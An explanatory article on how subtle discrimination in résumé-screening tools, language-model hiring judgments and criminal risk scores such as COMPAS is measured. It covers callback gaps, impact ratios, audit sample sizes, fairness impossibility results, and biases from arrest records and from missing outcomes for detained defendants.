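# Subtle discrimination in hiring and sentencing algorithms: how it is measured and what reduces it

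## The tools, and what counts as discrimination

Employers use software to sort job applications, and courts use statistical formulas to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Both kinds of tool turn facts about a person into a score, rank or recommendation, and a person usually makes the final decision. Designers build many of these tools from records of past decisions and arrests or, more recently, from large amounts of human writing, so the results very likely reflect some of the ways people have treated women, Black people, older people or disabled people. Much of the current research concerns subtle discrimination, which is unequal treatment that is too small, too indirect or too well rationalised for anyone to see in a single decision.

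### From application to interview

Suppose 400 people apply for a payroll clerk's job (the numbers are invented, but the sequence is typical). Each uploads a résumé to the employer's website, where software sorts it into fields for name, employers, dates, degrees and skills. The answer to a screening question, such as whether the applicant has a work permit, may rule them out immediately. The software then compares the fields with the job posting and ranks the applicants. A recruiter opens the top 40 résumés and phones ten people. The résumé in 41st place goes unread because it fell below the cutoff, so a small change in score affects the outcome only for the few applicants near that line.

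Older matching software scores a résumé on its words and fields. It counts how many of the posting's terms appear in the résumé and gives extra weight to some, such as a required licence. Later versions convert the résumé and the posting into long lists of numbers and measure how close the two lists are, so that "payroll" can match "salary administration". In the keyword versions, at least, an engineer can list everything that counts toward the score, and the applicant's name is normally not included.

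A language model, which is trained to predict text, takes the whole résumé and an instruction as input. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told each model to act as a hiring manager, gave it a candidate profile and the firm, title, location and date of a real posting, and required a one-word answer, yes or no. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked for a salary estimate, ten ranked job titles and a short written recommendation. Such a system has no list of scored items. Any word on the page can shift the answer, including the name, the pronouns or membership of a society for Black engineers, and nobody can simply look up how much weight the model gave it.

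### From questionnaire to sentence

A risk assessment instrument is a formula that turns facts about a defendant into a score for the chance of rearrest or another outcome. Suppose a court has convicted a 23-year-old man of burglary. Before his sentencing hearing, a probation officer interviews him, pulls his record and fills in a questionnaire on his age, earlier convictions, age at first arrest and past failures on probation, and in some places also his employment, housing and drug use. On an invented scale, he might get three points for his age, two for his two earlier convictions and one for a missed court date, for a total of six. The designers have checked how often police rearrested past defendants with each total and divided the scale into bands, and six falls in the "medium" band. COMPAS, the commercial instrument behind the best-known dispute in this field, uses a longer questionnaire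 and a secret formula but works in much the same way.

Before passing sentence, the judge sees the risk band in a report, along with the facts of the offence, the range the law allows and the lawyers' arguments. The judge can usually disregard the band. The questions used to produce it leave out race but include earlier convictions and age at first arrest, which both depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do.

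Much of the evidence on these instruments comes from pretrial release, where a judge decides, often within days of the arrest, whether an unconvicted defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. The score estimates the chance that the person will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, a matter of months. Researchers like pretrial data because these outcomes arrive quickly. But a finding about bail does not automatically hold for prison terms. Risk is close to the whole question at bail, while at sentencing the score has to cover years, and the judge must also weigh how much punishment the offence deserves, which no risk score measures.

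### What counts as discrimination

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race, sex, age or disability. If an employer would call 25 of 100 applicants under white names but only 23 of the same 100 under Black names, two people would miss a call because of disparate treatment. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) explains that US law forbids disparate treatment whether the employer dislikes a group or believes, even on the basis of averages, that its members are less productive.

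A neutral-looking practice has a disparate impact when it disadvantages a protected group, whatever the intent. A lifting test that 80% of men and 50% of women pass has a disparate impact on women, and the legal question is then whether the job requires the test. Kline and colleagues cite two cases from 2019 that show how disparate impact differs from disparate treatment. In one, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued a trucking company over a physical abilities test that allegedly screened out women. In the other, a retail chain was accused of disparate treatment because staff at two of its shops had told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for the job.

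A proxy falls between the two. It is permitted information, such as a college or postcode, that reveals or stands in for a protected trait. Suppose 80% of applicants from one postcode are Black, compared with 10% from the next. A formula that deducts points for the first postcode will mostly deduct them from Black applicants, even though it doesn't use race.

Four further terms describe what a tool does to whole groups.

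| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | The share of a group that is selected | 12 of 100 women advance: 12% |
| Impact ratio | A group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group | Women 12%, men 16%: 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75 |
| False positive rate | Among people who do not reoffend, the share who were labelled high risk | 200 people do not reoffend and 60 of them had the label: 30% |
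| Calibration | A given score means the same observed rate of the outcome in every group | Of those who scored 7, 60% of Black and 60% of white defendants reoffend |

Hiring audits rely on selection rates and impact ratios because these require only a record of decisions. New York City's audit law for hiring tools uses them too. US regulators have long treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. False positive rates and calibration also require data on outcomes. An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, so these two measures are used mostly in studies of risk scores, which use rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending.

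### How people decide without the tools

An algorithm that discriminates a little may still discriminate less than the people it replaces, so it matters how much those people discriminate. In hiring, the best evidence comes from matched-application tests, which submit applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership and compare the decisions. These tests measure the callback gap, the percentage-point difference between two groups' rates of being advanced to interview.

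For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They sent 4,870 invented résumés, usually four per advertisement, and randomly assigned each a distinctively white or distinctively Black name. Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%, an impact ratio of 0.67. The 3.2-point gap was about as large as the effect of eight more years of work experience. Better credentials did not close the gap, since a stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase that was not statistically significant.

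Their experiment also shows how a home address can act as a proxy for race. The researchers assigned addresses at random too, and those in richer, better-educated or whiter neighbourhoods drew more callbacks. Where housing is segregated, an employer who prefers such addresses will pass over more Black applicants, even without considering race.

Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that they counted callbacks rather than jobs or wages, that newspaper advertisements are only one way to find work, and that some employers may not notice a name or connect it with a race. The last limitation probably makes the measured gap too small. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a later résumé audit, notes that a weak signal of race pulls the estimated callback gap toward zero.

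Kline and colleagues ran a far larger version, sending 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. They sent up to 1,000 per firm, in five waves before and after the first pandemic shutdown. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. Employers favoured white names in 12 of the study's 13 months, and with this many applications, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. But the impact ratio is 0.92, so a regulator with a threshold of 0.8 would pass this result.

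Later papers report this study's racial gap differently. Keita and colleagues put it at 2.1 points, while Gao and colleagues put it at 1.6 and describe it as the gap within employers after an adjustment for occupation. The original article supports 2.1, the average difference between Black and white names across all applications, adjusted for the other details that the researchers varied. The number 1.6 appears there for other quantities, including the racial gap for one baseline type of résumé (a man under 40 with no associate degree, no club memberships and no stated pronouns) and an estimate of how widely the gap varies from firm to firm. When Kline and colleagues separate the influence of the firm from that of the job title, the mean gap is still 2.0 points.

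Discrimination varied widely between firms. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) graded 97 of the employers in a follow-up, *A Discrimination Report Card*. They estimated that the five worst-graded firms contacted white applicants 22% more often than Black ones, while the eleven best-graded firms showed very small gaps.

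Of the 108 firms, 83 already ran their hiring websites through an outside software provider, but the choice of provider explained only about a tenth of the variance in racial gaps between firms, by the article's estimates. Gaps were smaller at firms that telephoned applicants from fewer numbers, a sign of centralised hiring, and Kline and colleagues suggest that rules at these firms may leave less room for individual discretion. This is only a correlation, but results like it make automation look attractive. The experiment could not show whether personality tests screen out one group more than another, because the researchers made sure that every invented applicant passed any such test a website required.

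Employers discriminate by age and disability as well as race. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time. They also cite a meta-analysis in which disabled and older applicants fared at least as badly as ethnic minorities. Studies of algorithms that vary only race and sex therefore leave out some of the larger gaps in how human employers treat applicants.

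No comparable experiment exists for sentencing real defendants, because researchers can't present a judge with two people who differ only in race or sex. The best substitute is a regression on court records. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing* (2023) covers 309,411 people sentenced in federal court in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. It controls for offence, criminal history, guideline range, mandatory minimums and other factors. Black men received sentences 13.4% longer than white men, and Hispanic men 11.2% longer. Most of that difference came from the choice between prison and probation. Black men were 23.4% less likely than white men to get probation alone. Among people who did go to prison, Black men's terms were 4.7% longer than white men's, and Hispanic men's were 1.9% longer. Women received sentences 29.2% shorter than men.

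These figures are less reliable than the hiring ones. The U.S. Sentencing Commission had no data on the decisions of police and prosecutors. The estimate is too high if some of the remaining difference reflects facts that the judge knew but the data omit. It is too low if prosecutors charged Black defendants more harshly to begin with, because the controls remove the effect of that treatment. The data are also federal, whereas most sentencing instruments are used in state courts. The figures are still adequate as a rough measure of what an algorithm would have to beat.

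### Small gaps, and gaps that move

Gao and colleagues found a clear case of subtle discrimination in hiring. They gave 24,024 matched pairs of applications, differing only in the name, to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. In 94% of the pairs, the model gave both applicants the same answer. In the other 1,396, called discordant pairs, it favoured the white name 953 times and the Black name 443 times. The difference of 510 amounts to a callback gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names, about the same as the gap in human decisions at large employers. A rejected applicant could not detect this gap, and neither could a recruiter who checked a few dozen decisions. Even a discordant pair is weak evidence on its own, because almost a third of them favoured the Black name.

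The equivalent in sentencing is the 4.7% difference, which comes to about 17 days on a one-year term. A judge could give many lawful reasons for a difference that small.

Context-dependent discrimination is unequal treatment that appears, disappears or reverses depending on the job, the prompt, the place or the other facts of the case. Kline and colleagues found no difference between male and female names on average across all the employers they studied. Yet they estimated a gap of 6.1 points against men at clothing shops and 3.4 points against women at wholesalers of durable goods. These estimates come from only four and two firms respectively, so their exact sizes deserve some caution.

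Federal sentences shift in a similar way. Among prison terms of up to 18 months, Black men's were 6.8% longer than white men's, but among terms above five years they were about 1% shorter. Overall, Hispanic women received sentences 27.8% longer than white women's. Among women who went to prison, however, Hispanic women's terms were 5.9% shorter, so an analyst with only the prison records would have concluded that the courts favoured them.

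## Why averages and single fairness measures miss subtle discrimination

A gap between groups that changes direction from one job to another can disappear when an auditor combines the jobs. Suppose a screening tool handles 1,000 men and 1,000 women who apply for warehouse jobs, and another 1,000 of each who apply for office jobs. It advances 23% of the men and 17% of the women for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. Each job has a gap of 6 points and an impact ratio of 17 ÷ 23 = 0.74, low enough to concern a US regulator. Across both jobs, however, the tool advances 400 of 2,000 men and 400 of 2,000 women, so the overall gap is zero and the overall impact ratio is 1.

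Gaps can cancel in the same way when researchers pool different language models. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) estimates how being Black shifts a candidate's hiring result in each of ten base models, which have not had the post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Among three models from 2025, after controls for sex, age and other features of the application, the coefficient was −0.07 for Google's Gemma 3 and −0.06 for IBM's Granite 4, both against Black candidates, and +0.03, in their favour, for Baidu's Ernie 4.5. The simple average of all ten coefficients is −0.003, which is close to zero, but an employer buys one model, so its applicants face that model's gap rather than the average.

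An average can misstate the size of a gap even when the gap always favors the same group. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), language models gave women 13% more positive responses than equally qualified men, but this advantage grew with an occupation's hourly wage. The advantage is therefore probably smaller than 13% in low-paid work and larger in well-paid work.

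An overall average can also hide a gap that exists in every type of job if men and women apply for different jobs. Suppose a tool advances 30% of men and 26% of women for clerical jobs, and 14% of men and 10% of women for technical ones. It favours men by 4 percentage points in both. But if half of the men and three-quarters of the women apply for the clerical jobs, the overall rate is 22% for both sexes. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Matched-application tests avoid it because both members of a pair apply for the same job, but an audit of real applicants can't assume that men and women applied for the same mix of jobs.

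### How many people an audit needs

Examining each job separately can reveal gaps that an average hides, but it leaves fewer people in each comparison, and chance alone produces gaps in small samples. With 100 men and 100 women per job and a selection rate of 20%, an even-handed tool would still show gaps averaging about 4.5 percentage points in size, some favouring men and some favouring women.

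A short calculation gives the number of people that an auditor needs. Let p stand for the selection rate, d for the true gap and n for the number of people in each group. The difference between two observed rates varies by chance, and its standard error (the typical size of that variation) is √(2p(1 − p)/n). By convention, an auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and so disregards any gap smaller than 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in all. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives 15.7 × p(1 − p)/d², which statisticians usually round up:

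n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

At a selection rate of 20%, detecting a 2-point gap (about the size of the racial gap at large US employers) requires 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.02² = 6,400 people per group. Halving the gap quadruples the number required, so a 1-point gap requires 25,600 people per group, while a 10-point gap requires only 256.

With 1,000 people per group, an audit would detect the 2-point gap about one time in five. When it did, it would overestimate the gap, because at that sample size only an observed gap of about 3.5 points or more is statistically significant.

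The résumé experiment by Kline and colleagues had roughly 42,000 applications per race, enough to detect an average gap of less than 1 point. But any single firm received at most about 500 per race, so under the rule the smallest detectable gap at one firm is nearly 8 points. The experiment therefore provides much stronger evidence about employers in general than about any one employer.

Matching considerably reduces the sample size needed. Only discordant pairs, whose two members get different decisions, provide information about the gap, and these were about 6% of all pairs when Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo. At that rate, detecting a 2-point gap takes roughly 1,100 pairs. An auditor who has only real applicants' records can't use this method because the applicants all differ from one another.

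The requirement grows quickly when an auditor examines combinations of traits, but doing so is sometimes the only way to find the problem. For example, a tool might advance 24% of Black men and white women but only 16% of Black women and white men. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 20% for each race and each sex, so separate audits by race and by sex would show no disparity.

Suppose half of all applicants are women, 13% are Black and 20% are over 50, and these traits are uncorrelated. The table compares each group with all other applicants, again at a selection rate of 20%.

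| Group | Members among 10,000 applicants | Smallest gap that an audit of 10,000 can reliably detect | Applicants needed to detect a 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5,000 | 2.3 points | 12,800 |
| Black applicants | 1,300 | 3.4 points | 28,000 |
| Black women | 650 | 4.6 points | 53,000 |
| Black women over 50 | 130 | 10 points | 249,000 |

With 10,000 applicants, an auditor could reliably detect discrimination against Black women over 50 only if the tool advanced them at about half the rate of everyone else.

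Real data sets are often far too small for this. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit method for clinical risk models, solves the same formula for d to find the smallest detectable gap. In its simulations, the model recognised patients who had the condition 5 percentage points less often in one group than in another. The chance of detecting this gap was 9% with 500 patients per group and 73% with 8,000. None of the 78 subgroups in its benchmark had 8,000 patients. The median subgroup had 308, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

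The number of comparisons also grows. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no traits, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, without including age. Testing all of these groups at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 130 false alarms for a tool that did not discriminate. A threshold strict enough to prevent them would require more than three times as many people in each group.

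### Small groups and the burden of proof

When a group is small enough, even the rejection of every member isn't statistically significant evidence of disadvantage. For example, if a tool advances 20% of applicants overall, the probability that it rejects all 13 members of a group by chance is 0.8 to the power of 13, or 5.5%, which is above the usual 5% limit. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates this kind of boundary for groups of different sizes.

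A fixed threshold, such as an impact ratio of 0.8, ignores group size. If the overall selection rate is 20%, a group of 20 matches it with four selections, but three give a ratio of 0.75, so one selection determines whether the tool passes. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) criticises such thresholds for ignoring sampling error. It replaces the single figure with a range of plausible values, using one method for large groups and another for small ones.

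*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns such ranges into a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. A 10-point gap with a margin of error of 6 points scores 4, and one with a margin of 14 points scores zero. This keeps engineers from distorting a model to correct noise. But a small enough group will score zero no matter how badly the tool treats it.

An earlier approach, which Himmelreich and colleagues attribute to Kearns and colleagues, multiplies each group's disparity by the group's share of the population and requires the product to stay below a limit. The weighting makes estimation feasible, but it gives small groups less protection. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data has no protection, because even the largest possible disparity would pass.

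Himmelreich and colleagues object that weighting a group's disparity by its share of the data lowers the standard for the people who may need it most and discourages developers from collecting data. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time overall but only 15% of the time for one group. If the group is 1% of the data, the weighted disparity is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, and the model passes. If the developer gathers more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the weighted disparity becomes 0.14, and the same model fails.

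They propose choosing openly who bears the burden of proof. An optimist presumes that the model works well enough for every group until the data show otherwise, and a pessimist presumes that it does not. If "well enough" means 70% accuracy and the audit includes 100 members of a group, then under their formulas the optimist would accept any observed accuracy above about 62%, while the pessimist would require about 77%. The gap between these thresholds is wider for smaller groups. No statistical method can settle which threshold to use, because the choice depends on who should bear the consequences of missing data.

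### The COMPAS dispute

Even with a large sample, two reasonable measures can give conflicting results for the same tool. The best-known example is the dispute over COMPAS. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. They began with two arrests in Florida. COMPAS gave a risk score of 8 out of 10 to an 18-year-old Black woman who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend and had only juvenile misdemeanours on her record. It gave a 3 to a 41-year-old white man who had shoplifted tools worth $86 and had already served five years for armed robbery. Two years later, the woman had no new charges, and the man was serving an eight-year sentence for a later theft.

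This comparison proves little by itself, since the two differed in age and much else, and being young raises a COMPAS score considerably. The case against COMPAS rests on the statistics in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The journalists obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and searched court and jail records for new offences over the following two years. They counted scores of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as higher risk. The results for Black and white defendants were as follows.

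| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate: higher-risk scores among people who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (44.9%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| False negative rate: low-risk scores among people who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Reoffenders among people with higher-risk scores | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

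ProPublica emphasised the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score, and white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black ones to have a low score.

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, relied on the last row. A higher-risk score was about equally predictive for both races, and if anything, Black defendants with such a score were slightly more likely to reoffend than white defendants with one. Other researchers added that the scores were calibrated by race. The figures that both sides cited were roughly correct.

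*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also changes the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffend, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why the measures conflict

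Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' findings are linked by arithmetic. The link involves four quantities:

- p, the base rate, is the share of a group that reoffends.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders who have a high-risk label.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
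- FPR is the false positive rate.

Take a group of 1,000 people in which p is 50% and TPR and PPV are both 0.6. Of the 500 people who reoffend, 300 have the high-risk label (p × TPR × 1,000). Those 300 make up 60% of everyone with the label, so 500 people have it in total and 200 of them do not reoffend. In symbols, the number of false positives is the number of true positives multiplied by (1 − PPV)/PPV. The 200 false positives come from the 500 people who do not reoffend ((1 − p) × 1,000), which makes the false positive rate 40%. Combining the steps gives:

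FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If a second group has a base rate of 40% and the same TPR and PPV of 0.6, its false positive rate is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6, or 27%. The label is equally predictive in both groups and identifies the same share of reoffenders, yet people who never reoffend are 1.5 times as likely to be given it if they are in the first group.

The same formula helps break down the 21-point COMPAS gap. If white defendants had kept their own base rate but had the TPR and PPV of Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been 27.5%. If Black defendants had kept their own base rate but had the TPR and PPV of white defendants, their false positive rate would have been 38.3%. The difference in base rates accounts for about 15 to 17 of the 21 points, depending on the comparison.

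A gap in false positive rates can still mean longer sentences for people who would not reoffend. Chouldechova considers a hypothetical policy in which a court gives the maximum sentence to everyone labeled high-risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the racial difference in average sentence equals the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the range between the minimum and maximum sentences. With ProPublica's figures and a range of 12 months, Black defendants in this group would get sentences about 2.6 months longer on average.

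Differences in the defendants' records do not fully explain the gap either. Chouldechova found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The odds were still 1.7 times as high after she controlled for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result about scores, without any cutoff. The first condition is that scores are calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The other two are that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that people who do not reoffend do too. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups reoffend at the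 same rate.

Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If reoffenders in the group have an average score of y and everyone else has an average score of x, then p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, and therefore x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If y is 0.6 in both groups, x has to be 0.4 where the base rate is 50% and 0.27 where it is 40%. When y is the same in both groups, x can match only if the base rates match or if prediction is perfect, with y at 1 and x at 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions (calibration, equal y and equal x) only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to a human judge's estimates as much as to a formula's.

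A tool's error rates can differ between groups by much more than the base rates require, so someone may still be at fault for the gap. The size of the unavoidable gap also depends on how well the tool predicts. If TPR and PPV in the earlier example rise from 0.6 to 0.9, the false positive rates fall to 10% and 6.7%, and the gap shrinks from 13 points to 3. A court could also equalize error rates by accepting unequal predictive values, for instance by using a different cutoff for each group, although this has its own drawbacks. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly do not recommend which condition to give up.

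The theorem also takes the recorded base rates as given, regardless of what produced them. It does not justify a gap in a matched-application test, because the test's design removes any difference in base rates.

### Error rates and the spread of risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel think the conflict matters less than it seems because error rates are a poor measure of discrimination. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), they describe the impossibility theorems as "primarily identifying incompatibilities between various problematic fairness criteria". They consider a decision fair if it holds everyone to the same standard, so they would look at people near the cutoff and check whether Black defendants are jailed at a level of risk at which white defendants are released. A false positive rate also counts people far from the cutoff, so it depends on how risk is spread within each group.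 Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

Two groups can have different false positive rates even when the risk score is accurate and the judge applies one rule to everyone. Suppose every defendant has either a 60% or a 20% risk of reoffending, the score reports each person's risk correctly, and the judge jails anyone above 50%. Group A has 50 people at each level. Of its 60 members who would not reoffend, 20 go to jail, a false positive rate of 33%. Group B has 25 people at the higher level and 75 at the lower. Of its 70 members who would not reoffend, 10 go to jail, a rate of 14%.

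A group's false positive rate can fall while its treatment gets worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors begin to pursue minor drug offences that mostly involve Black people. If this brought 60 more people with a 20% risk into group A, and the judge released all of them, the group's false positive rate would drop from 33% to 19%. Nobody in the group would be better off, and 60 people would have a new criminal case.

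In a 2023 expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues apply the argument to medicine, where decision-makers and patients mostly want the same thing. Diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than among white Americans (9%). If doctors screen everyone whose risk is at least 1.5%, they will screen 79% of the Asian Americans who do not have the disease and 67% of the white Americans who do not. Equalising these rates would mean skipping some higher-risk Asian patients or testing some white patients with little reason to be tested. The paper also proves that, for almost any set of group risk distributions, the best single cutoff produces unequal false positive rates.

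This is a strong objection to treating a difference in false positive rates as proof of discrimination, but a weaker defence of any particular tool, because it assumes that the measured risk is the true risk. Suppose that 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch half of the reoffenders in one group and three-quarters in the other. The recorded reoffending rates will be 20% and 30%. A score built on those records will rate the second group as riskier and will still pass a calibration test, since the test uses the same records. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this point and call such bias in recorded outcomes "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning".

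The spread of risk within a group depends on what the designers chose to measure as well as on the group itself. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that wants to turn away Black borrowers. Suppose 20% of borrowers default in one postcode and 5% in another, whatever their race, and most Black applicants live in the first. If the bank scores applicants by postcode alone, its scores are calibrated by race, so an auditor who checked only calibration would pass it. The bank can then cite those scores when it refuses nearly all of its Black applicants, even though income and credit history, which it left out, would have shown that many of them were safe borrowers.

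Whether COMPAS appears fair can depend on which groups an auditor compares. Its scores are roughly calibrated by race in Broward County, but not by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. In ProPublica's data, 47.5% of women with a high-risk rating reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. A judge who took the scores at face value would therefore have held women to a stricter standard than men. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

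## What criminal justice records show about risk scores

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute treated court and jail records of new offences as the truth about who had reoffended, as nearly all tests of risk scores do. Researchers take people whom a court or prison released a few years earlier, work out the score each would have had at the time, and check who had a new arrest within a set period, such as two years. They usually report calibration and the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one. Tossing a coin would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1. Most widely used scores have AUCs between 0.65 and 0.8.

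The records have two faults that these statistics can't reveal. The first is label bias, where "label" means the recorded outcome that a score is trained to predict. Police learn of only some offences, and of a larger share where they patrol more, so rearrest measures policing as well as offending. The second is the problem of selective labels. Outcomes are missing for people whom a judge detained, because someone in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a burglary.

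### When arrests stand in for offences

Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 40% reoffend within two years. Heavily patrolled neighbourhoods are home to 800 people in group A and 200 in group B, and police there arrest three-quarters of those who reoffend. Elsewhere, they arrest a quarter. A score based only on neighbourhood will put the chance of a new arrest at 30% in the heavily patrolled areas and 10% elsewhere.

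| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 30% | 800 | 200 |
| New arrests among them | 240 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| People with a score of 10% | 200 | 800 |
| New arrests among them | 20 (10%) | 80 (10%) |
| Average score | 26% | 14% |
| People who actually reoffend | 400 (40%) | 400 (40%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups and has a respectable AUC of 0.66 for new arrests, but its AUC for actual reoffending is 0.5, no better than chance. If a court treats 30% as high risk, it will label 80% of group A and 20% of group B high risk, with the same proportions among people who never reoffend. A larger sample would make these figures more precise but would not change them.

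Most American risk assessment tools leave out a person's neighbourhood, but they usually give a lot of weight to criminal history, which depends partly on where police patrol.

Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp's *Risk, Race, and Recidivism* (2016) used the records of 34,794 federal offenders to study the Post Conviction Risk Assessment. Federal probation officers use this score to help decide how closely to supervise someone, but it does not inform the sentence. Black and white people with the same score were about equally likely to be arrested again. Black people had higher scores on average, however, and criminal history accounted for about two-thirds of the difference.

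Skeem and Lowenkamp concluded that criminal history is not just a proxy for race, because it helps explain why Black and white people have different rates of new arrest. On this view, criminal history provides real information about risk and also accounts for most of the racial disparity in scores. An agency that dropped it would rate fewer Black people as high-risk, but its predictions would probably be less accurate.

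This is good evidence about new arrests but weaker evidence about new offences. In the invented example, neighbourhood also accounts statistically for the whole difference in arrests between groups A and B, even though the groups offend equally. Skeem and Lowenkamp partly address this objection by looking separately at arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion.

### Filling in the outcomes of detained defendants

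Defendants whom judges detain before trial are probably riskier than those they release, so testing a score only on released defendants could misjudge it. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used differences between judges to estimate the missing outcomes for detained defendants in New York City. The city's courts assign bail judges almost at random within a given courtroom and time, so the judges see comparable defendants, but some release many more than others.

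Suppose (the numbers are invented) that among judges who release 70% of defendants, 24% of the people released miss a court date or are arrested again. This misconduct rate is 27% for judges who release 80% and 30% for judges who release 90%, because more lenient judges release riskier people. If this trend continues, the rate would be 33% for a judge who released everyone, and that is the estimate for all defendants, including those whom real judges detained.

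Arnold and colleagues did this separately by race, using data on 595,186 cases and 268 judges from 2008 to 2013. They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. They also trained an algorithm on the released defendants, using the current charge and criminal history but not race, ethnicity or gender. They set its cutoff to release 73% of defendants, the same share that the judges released. The algorithm was built for research, and no court used it.

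The algorithm that Arnold and colleagues studied recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. To measure discrimination, they compared white and Black defendants who would commit misconduct if released, and separately compared those who would not. The average gap was still 7.9 points in favour of white defendants. A simpler score, modelled on a common pretrial instrument, had a gap of 6.7 points.

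By their estimates, the algorithm would release 65% of white defendants who would commit misconduct (0.226 ÷ 0.346), compared with 49% of Black defendants who would do so (0.213 ÷ 0.436). Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. An auditor who looked only at false positive rates, which ProPublica emphasised for COMPAS, might have missed this discrimination, because it consists mostly of leniency towards white defendants who go on to miss court or get arrested.

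Selective labels had little effect on the estimated racial gap. If Arnold and colleagues had used only released defendants, their estimate would have been 1.2 points lower, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. But New York releases most defendants, and the distortion could be larger in a court that detains more.

Judges are not obviously better or worse than the algorithm. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, attributed about two-thirds of the racial gap in the judges' release rates to the disparate impact of their decisions. The corresponding share for the algorithm was 76%.

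Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, traced the problem to a score's inputs. In a linear score, each input's contribution to the racial gap is its weight multiplied by the racial difference in that input among people with the same misconduct potential. In an invented example, if Black defendants were 10 percentage points more likely than equally risky white defendants to have a felony conviction, and a conviction added 12 points to the score, that input would raise Black defendants' scores by 1.2 points on average. In the New York data, nearly all of the inputs raised Black defendants' scores relative to those of white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and the overall gap was 2.5 percentage points.

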